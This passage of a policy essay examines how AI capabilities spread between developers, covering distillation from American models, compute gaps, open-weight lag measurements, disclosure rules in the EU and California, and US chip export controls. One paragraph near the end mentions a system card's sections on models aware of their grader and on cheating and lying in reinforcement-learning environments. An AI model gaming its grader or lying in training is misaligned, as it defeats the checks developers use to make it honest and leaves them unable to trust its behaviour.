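Lambert and Epoch AI think that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share is less than 1 percent of the total and well under half of the 4 billion tokens it used to distill R1. That share could have helped with a particular skill, but it can't explain much of DeepSeek's general progress unless the real number was far higher.

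The counts come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check its logs. The counts also don't show how many of the exchanges ended up in a training set. In April the White House made the broader accusation that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running such campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the House intelligence committee.

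Independent evidence is weaker. Researchers have tried to trace distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse, and some results suggest that DeepSeek switched from distilling OpenAI's models to distilling Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from text written by DeepSeek's models. Models can pick up each other's habits without anyone intending it, because the web now contains so much of their writing.

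Distillation makes it harder to say where the secrets lie, because a student model gets some of the benefit of its teacher's data, algorithm and compute without access to any of them.

### A tenfold gap in compute

A competitor can't copy computing power. It has to buy chips, rent them or, if export controls prevent that, smuggle them. Renting is the fastest, but a government can cut off rented chips at once, though the renter keeps any model it has already trained. Amodei told ChinaTalk that for this reason he worried less about Chinese companies renting American chips than about their owning them. A company that owns enough chips can train one model after another. Amodei thought China would probably be making chips as good as American ones within 10 to 15 years. By comparison, DeepSeek had the method behind reasoning models in four months.

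Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI argues that companies with so much less compute probably can't make up for it through methods and distillation, even though these spread faster than chips do.

The argument depends on who benefits from each improvement. If the leader has G times the follower's compute, and an improvement makes the leader a times as efficient and the follower b times, the gap in effective compute becomes

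G × a/b.

If the gap G is 10, a new optimizer that makes both companies three times as efficient leaves it at 10. Distillation from the leader's model helps only the follower. If it makes the follower four times as efficient, the gap falls to 2.5.

The essay predicts that the leaders will, if anything, invent better methods faster than followers. Testing ideas takes compute, some ideas pay off only at large scale, and the leaders can outbid others for researchers. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. A follower could still close the gap by inventing better methods than the leader. Having few chips may even help, since it gives a company more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a failed experiment on a huge run is very expensive. DeepSeek's record shows that this happens.

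Copying the leader's methods doesn't close the gap either. It can remove an advantage in algorithms, but the leader can copy the follower's methods too and still has more chips. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others hasn't spared them the cost of finding out what works. The essay cites an economic study in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by other firms with similar technology went with a 2 to 3 percent rise in a firm's market value. That benefit is real, but a change in market value is hard to compare with a tenfold difference in compute.

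Only distillation clearly favors the follower, and the essay guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

There is a good case against this conclusion. If the estimate for o1 is roughly right, DeepSeek has already matched a leading model with about a tenth of the training compute. The tenfold gap in total spending also includes the chips that serve customers, and a company with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into research. Most importantly, a competitor may not need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese open-weight models, can really do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue to over $65 billion a year. A cheap model that does those tasks well enough can take customers from a better one.

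Epoch AI accepts some of this. It doesn't rule out another breakthrough like reasoning models, and it notes that Chinese developers may be aiming for cheap models rather than frontier ones. It also says the gap could grow because the leaders are building much larger data centers and can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. The argument is convincing about who will have the most capable model at a given moment, but less convincing about who can compete for most of the work customers pay for.

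### What a four-month lag measures

The most common measure of how fast all the inputs together spread is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than Epoch's earlier finding of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

For each day in the period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on their combined index of benchmarks. They then found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one, and counted the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the scoring. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in score is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and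 GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, which suggests an even longer lag.

Later measurements use other tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results from the autumn for hacking and for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

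| Measurement | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, on a model of June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag for hacking had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's earlier tests, so it isn't clear whether the overall lag is growing or shrinking. The lag does seem longer on specialized tests than on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers optimize more for the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, and models that outsiders can't test don't count towards the frontier. For both reasons, the true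 lag is probably longer than four months.

Even an accurate measure of the lag wouldn't show which input had spread. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored nearly six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If methods across the field cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, then six months of ordinary progress explains a factor of about 3. Distillation from American models, better data or unpublished methods of Moonshot's own could explain the remaining factor of nearly 4. That remainder may also not be real, since Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative and the rate of progress is very uncertain.

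Changes in the lag would be more informative than its length about what followers depend on. If they depend mainly on distillation, they should fall further behind once the leaders hide their models' reasoning and close suspicious accounts. If they depend mainly on published methods, those measures should make little difference, and the lag should grow when Chinese companies stop publishing. If they are short of chips, they should lag most in abilities that need very large training runs and least in those that a few billion tokens of fine-tuning can teach.

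## What developers disclose and where transparency rules should look

Much of the uncertainty about how far followers lag comes from figures that the leading developers don't publish. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, and then trained further on human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the compute, the training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Its GPT-3 paper three years earlier had listed the number of layers, each source's share of the training text and the compute.

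### What recent documents leave out

Closed developers now publish much longer documents, but these mostly cover testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and the section on training data and process takes up less than one. Anthropic writes that it used a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and that its cleaning methods included deduplication and classification. The section gives no dataset size or compute figure.

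Open-weight and fully open developers publish much more:

| Model | Algorithm | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, closed | Stages of training in general terms | Kinds of source and two cleaning methods, without sizes | No figure |
| DeepSeek-V4, open-weight | Architecture, number of parameters, remedies for unstable training | 33 trillion tokens, but not the text itself | About 10²⁵ FLOP, by 6ND |
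| Olmo 3, fully open | Complete code and recipe | The text itself, roughly 6 trillion tokens | About 10²⁴ FLOP, by 6ND |

Anyone can calculate DeepSeek's training compute from its published parameter and token counts, whereas closed developers usually hide both numbers. OpenAI announced that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. But calculating the compute also requires knowing how long the run lasted and how fast the chips ran. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30 days of training would use about 10²⁶ FLOP and 120 days would use four times as much. Newer chips can run considerably faster.

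Developers who publish their weights rarely publish their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Companies can also become less open. Meta described Llama 3's training in detail but released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

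### The Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of companies comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each had disclosed about the model that was its flagship in May 2025. The table gives the percentage of indicators that some of the companies satisfied in each area:

| Company | How it acquired data | Size and makeup of the data | Compute | Basic model information |
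|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 | 44 | 75 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 26 | 38 |

Three more indicators cover training methods. About half the companies described the stages of training and the objective of each, and only IBM released code for training and running its model.

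OpenAI's score of zero for basic model information, which includes size and architecture, doesn't necessarily mean that its algorithm is a valuable secret. A company might want to hide the size of even a completely ordinary Transformer, because the number of parameters gives outsiders half of what they need to calculate its training compute and a good idea of what the model costs to run.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and Wan and colleagues raised the standard for others. Some developers also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP but gave no compute figure for its 2025 model.

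IBM's perfect scores in these areas show that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, so it had much less to lose than a company that spends billions.

### Who must disclose what

At the end of 2026, the main rules in the European Union and California were these:

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must disclose | To whom |
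|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Sources and types of training content | The public |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | The same providers, except for open-source models without "systemic risk" | Design, training methods, data, compute and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the European Commission designates | That a model has reached the threshold, and any serious incidents | The Commission and its AI Office |
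| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | A summary of the training datasets | The public |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety practices, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The public, and the state for incidents |

Neither of the rules aimed specifically at training data requires a company to publish its compute. The EU's technical documentation is the only item on the list that covers all three inputs in detail, and it isn't public.

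### Europe's public summary and confidential file

The public summary of training content required by the AI Act is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", according to the Act's preamble, as quoted in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

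Providers fill in a six-page form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". They identify the model, then list or describe their public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Large companies must name the top 10 percent of crawled domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

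The form requires much less detail about quantities. For text, a provider can tick one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a collection 6,000 times smaller. The form also has no required field for quality filters like FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

A provider can also answer in very general terms. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirms that it obtained private text, images, video and audio from third parties. It says these datasets span "a diverse set of domains and contexts", a description from which an author or a competitor can learn almost nothing.

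The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries, none from a major provider. OpenAI published its summary for Astra later, so enforcement may be having some effect.

The confidential documentation covers much more than the public training summary. Annex XI of the Act requires a provider to record the model's architecture and size, its training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimize for. The provider must also record how it obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how much compute it used for training. Officials who request the file must protect any trade secrets in it. Providers of open-source models don't have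 to keep this file unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

### California's data law in court

AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a developer's summary to cover twelve items. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, groups them into sources, data types, intellectual-property status, personal information, processing and synthetic data. The law is broader than the European form because its processing item covers how and why developers cleaned or modified their data. Developers must also give the number of data points, though a general range is enough. The law doesn't require them to disclose anything about architecture or compute.

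Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries of their training data, but xAI sued California's attorney general three days before the state's training data law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, compels speech, and is too vague.

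The vagueness argument has some force, because the law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and officials had given no guidance, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) points out. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the one about trade secrets. If a developer can comply in very general terms, it needn't reveal any secret, and if nobody knows what the law requires, it is hard to show that it requires revealing one.

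In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this wasn't a ruling that the law is constitutional, only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

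The newsletter gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. The summary might give her the name of a dataset and the period of collection, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works. Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that developers couldn't comply because much of the necessary information doesn't exist. Web pages usually lack reliable records of who owns each paragraph and picture.

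### Compute as a trigger

Compute thresholds decide which developers have extra duties. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

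A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, before anyone can test what the model can do. It works best if the algorithm is common knowledge, since more compute then means a more capable model. If a company had a secret method that made training ten times as compute-efficient, it could stay just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and match a model trained with nearly 10²⁶ FLOP using ordinary methods.

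DeepSeek-V4 is close to the European threshold. The formula 6ND gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 3 percent too little. Post-training and the parts of attention that the formula ignores may well push the total above 10²⁵. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, o1 is above the threshold and R1 below it, although the two models performed about equally well.

A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve, so it can't replace testing. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 10²⁴ FLOP. This decline matters less if the threshold is meant to catch the newest and largest models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

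### The case for disclosing data and compute

If the leading developers all use much the same public algorithm, requiring them to describe it would produce similar accounts of the Transformer. Transparency rules should then concentrate on data and compute, because differences in these make one model better than another.

The argument for disclosure is most convincing for compute. A company could publish one rounded figure without giving competitors anything to copy. They could compare the figure with the model's scores to learn how efficient the company's methods are, but they wouldn't learn what those methods are. The figure would help researchers a lot, since Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's guess at GPT-4.5's compute.

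The figure should cover experiments as well as the final run. IBM spent only $2 million of its $10 million on the final pretraining run. It spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on hyperparameter searches, and $2 million on post-training and its experiments. A company that reported only the final run would leave out most of what it took to build the model.

A second reason to disclose training data is that people have an interest in knowing if their books or medical records are in it, even if the company also has a valuable secret algorithm. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early image generator, which was possible only because outsiders had access to it.

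That example supports requiring more disclosure than AB 2013 does. A summary describing a dataset as billions of images from the web wouldn't have revealed the abusive ones. To find them, the researchers had to examine the data itself. Summaries are more useful for showing people where to look and whom to ask.

### Companies whose advantage is their data

A company with an ordinary algorithm and unusually good data has the most to lose from data disclosure. xAI claims that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public, and this is plausibly true of at least some of them. Even a supplier's name can help a competitor, who can then approach the same supplier.

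Most of a dataset's value is in its content or the method of producing it. A competitor who reads that a company trained on 50,000 medical questions written by doctors learns what kind of data to buy, but still has to pay doctors to write the questions. But knowing the rules of a good filter is enough to copy it. It would therefore make sense to publish the sources and amounts of data in some detail, and to keep the exact filters and reinforcement-learning questions confidential.

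Companies may also be hiding their data for reasons that have little to do with trade secrets. Wan and colleagues cite copyright litigation as an incentive for secrecy, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A disclosure that helps an author sue is costly to the developer, but one stated purpose of the European summary is to help people enforce their rights. That cost is therefore a poor reason to weaken the rule, unless one thinks the underlying copyright claims are bad.

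### Rewards shape behavior too

Two models with the same pretraining data and compute can behave very differently if their developers reward different things. Suppose a model thinks it has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and can also reply that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing has an expected reward of p, so it always pays to guess. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the expected reward from guessing is

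p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and the model does better to admit ignorance whenever p is below one half. Changing one number in the grader could thus make a model more or less honest about what it doesn't know. A summary of its training text wouldn't reveal the change.

Developers credit methods as well as data. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes improvements in alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends) to changes ranging from the makeup of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. The claim that the algorithm is common knowledge is weakest for post-training, as the difficulty of reproducing R1 showed.

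Graders are arguably data too, and extending the data rules to them would help, but it isn't clear that a program for scoring answers counts as a "dataset" under AB 2013. Testing how a model behaves is essential, but it doesn't replace asking how the model learned to behave that way, because testers can miss behavior that is rare or that they didn't think to look for. With a description of the rewards, they would know where to look. Developers could provide one without releasing the grader. For example, they could state whether it penalized wrong answers and whether people or other models did the grading.

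Anthropic's system card has a chapter on reviewing the training data, with sections on models that show awareness of the grader and on cheating and lying in RL environments. The card is informative about training even though it contains almost nothing about the amount of data or compute. Disclosure rules that covered only data and compute would give Anthropic no credit for this chapter and wouldn't require other companies to write one.

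### Publishing or telling a regulator

Confidential disclosure avoids much of this conflict. A regulator can ask for exact figures, filters and reward designs, compare them with the company's records, and keep them from competitors. Publishing a valuable method that is only a few lines long would destroy the secret, but a regulator could check the method's effects on safety without making it public. The EU's technical documentation is based on this idea.

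The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarizes its brief supporting California's law, argues that the public itself needs more information about systems that shape what people read online. A confidential file can't help an author who doesn't know that a company used her book, or outside researchers like those who found the abusive images in the public dataset. European providers also hand over their documentation only on request, so it could go unread if the AI Office had too few staff.

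Regulators also create a security problem if they collect the secrets of every leading developer in one place, because a spy would need to get into only one organization. Officials could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company and taking away only their conclusions, but they would need enough expertise to understand it on site.

Developers can disclose some information publicly and some confidentially, depending on how easily a competitor could use it. They could publish rounded compute figures, the kinds and amounts of data, and a plain description of what they rewarded in training, because these would help a competitor little. They should disclose exact filters, graders and unpublished optimizer changes only in confidence. The names of private data suppliers are a harder case, because authors need them to find out where their work went, but competitors could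 use them to decide what data to buy.

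## Where export controls should focus

Export controls, like disclosure rules, can target data, algorithms, compute or know-how. Since October 2022 the United States has mostly targeted compute. It restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to slow down Chinese AI developers. If a few unpublished lines of code are worth as much as Amodei claims, the government may be focusing too much on chips.

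### Why chips are the usual target

Chips suit export controls because nobody can copy them the way they copy a file, and because few companies supply them. Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that other companies can buy, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

Chips are also easy to measure. US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the rating stays the same.

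Officials can also count chips, which nobody could do with algorithmic secrets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000.

Published knowledge mostly falls outside US export rules. The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to technology or software that is publicly available without restrictions on further distribution, apart from a few exceptions such as some encryption code. Conference papers and code on a public website qualify. The regulations also exclude fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish the results and are free to do so. So nobody needs a license to send microgpt, the GRPO paper or Olmo 3's weights to China.

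The regulations can cover unpublished knowledge. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office has legally exported it to China. But the government first has to put the technology on its control list or restrict the person receiving it, and the list has no general entry for methods of training language models. One of the few controls on AI software, introduced in January 2020, covers a narrow class of programs that train neural networks to analyze satellite images.

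### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with rules that varied by group of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It would also have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

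That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse a license for such chips. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, they now decide case by case. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

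The seller must certify that exports won't delay American orders, and that its shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

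On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. His department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them by May. The House committee later disclosed 879,000 chip approvals dating from December 2025 to May 2026, so nearly all of those chips were still undelivered when Kessler spoke.

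Sales then picked up for a while. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's revenue from H200s in China at $2.4 billion for the three months to October. At about $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. The Chinese government had also held back purchases until the middle of the year, so the number of licenses is a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers have.

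The approved quantities were large enough to matter. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested. Tencent's chip model isn't specified in the committee's records, but if the chips were H200s that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could do about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

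### Renting, equipment and weights

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of the new data centers there sold computing time to customers in China.

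The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this business. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Linked data centers count as one. Centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

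The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would do 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is more than twice the compute of Olmo 3 but less than 1 percent of the estimate for Grok 4. Under this rule, a Chinese company can thus still rent enough chips for experiments and mid-sized models without its supplier needing a license, but not enough for a frontier run at a single site.

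The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

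The bureau now maintains that part of the restriction is old. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an existing rule covers hardware exported "for an entity" based in China. According to the bureau, this has always included hardware for a foreign data center if a Chinese company is the main remote user. Companies that read the phrase more narrowly may have broken the law for years without knowing it.

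The November rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The main rules in December 2026 are therefore:

| Item | US export rule |
|---|---|
| H200s and slower advanced chips for China | License, decided case by case |
| Faster AI chips for China | License, with a presumption of refusal |
| Advanced chips for data centers that provide over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | License, decided case by case |
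| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License, except for qualifying American companies |
| Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates | License, except for preapproved parties |
| Equipment for making advanced chips in China | License |
| Unpublished model weights | No specific control |
| Published papers, code and weights | Mostly outside the rules |

The controls on equipment also began in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan, where most of the other leading toolmakers are based, introduced similar controls in 2023.

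### Amodei on DeepSeek and chips

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Many investors seemed to think that good models no longer needed so many chips. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies put the savings into training a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much to them.

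He also thought DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with the usual decline in costs. He judged it close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower but not dramatically lower cost. He expected that AI systems better than almost all people at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips, and that China could build them too if it got that many.

According to the loss formula in the 2020 scaling-law paper, a company with ten times as many chips as its competitor has a loss about 12 percent lower when everyone uses the same method. That percentage is the same whether the method leaves compute efficiency unchanged or raises it a hundredfold. Better methods also make each chip more valuable. If efficiency triples, 10,000 smuggled chips do the work that 30,000 did before, so the same failure of enforcement does more damage.

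Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. It requires extra compute to keep producing improvements that matter, and chip controls would be less effective against cheap Chinese models that are good enough for most customers.

### Methods that need many chips

Controls on chips would have a stronger effect if the best algorithms also needed a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility. It calls innovations "compute-dependent" if their benefit depends on scale, and "compute-independent" if they help about equally at every scale.

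Their compute-independent examples include rotary position encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention. They classify the Transformer, sparse attention and mixtures of experts as compute-dependent. For the Transformer, they compared the training compute of translation systems from 2017. A small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger Transformer matched a group of older models that used about 50 times as much compute. They estimate a gain of 4.8 to 7 times from sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones, and about 7 times from mixtures of experts.

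Sanderson and colleagues then trained nanoGPT models of two sizes. Compute-independent changes gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. This fits the theory, but the experiment showed only that the disadvantage disappeared in the larger model. The evidence that these methods bring large gains at scale comes from other people's models, which differ in more than one respect.

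The line between the two classes is also partly a matter of judgment. Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that even a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters was nearly eight times as efficient as an LSTM. Both groups agree that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show what this growth means for a company short of chips. With a tenth of the compute, the part of the loss that training can reduce is

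10^0.067 = 1.17 times as high with LSTMs, and

10^0.093 = 1.24 times as high with Transformers.

The Transformer raised the penalty for having a tenth of the chips from 17 to 24 percent. These figures come from very small models, but if future breakthroughs have a similar effect, controls on chips will become more effective as algorithms improve.

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless stress the limits of hardware controls, because a company with few chips can still find and use compute-independent improvements. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, about 11 times as many, on better chips and performed no better. The difference in FLOP is about as large. But they also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".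 His remark is some evidence that the controls constrain even a company that is very good at saving compute.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The most general objection to chip controls is that training a dangerous model takes less compute every year, so a company with few chips will eventually be able to train one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) accept this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, but they distinguish two effects of better methods. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of compute produces a better model, so the developers with the most compute benefit too.

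The 2020 paper *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* made the same distinction for data. In its model, a better method trained on d examples performs as well as the old method trained on g(d) examples, where g(d) is greater than d. Someone with little data can then reach an old standard of performance, and someone with a lot of data can exceed it.

Suppose the leading developer has ten times as much compute as a follower, neither gets more chips, and better methods triple the efficiency of both every year. The follower matches today's leading model after t years, where

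3^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

By then each of the leader's chips does the work of ten today, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten. A third developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 4.2 years to train today's leading model.

More generally, if a control cuts a competitor's compute by a factor of k, and efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the control delays any given capability by ln k / ln r years:

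| Cut in the competitor's compute | Delay if efficiency triples every year | Delay if it grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the delay, even though the leader stays ten times ahead. Whether this undermines the case for controls depends on the danger in question. If the danger is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the level of capability that matters is fixed, and controls only delay reaching it, which leaves more time to prepare. If the danger is that China could overtake the United States militarily, relative position matters more, and controls can keep working for as long as the gap in compute lasts and better models still bring a military advantage. Amodei's argument is mainly about relative position, and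 the objection from falling compute needs is mainly about fixed capabilities, so both can be right.

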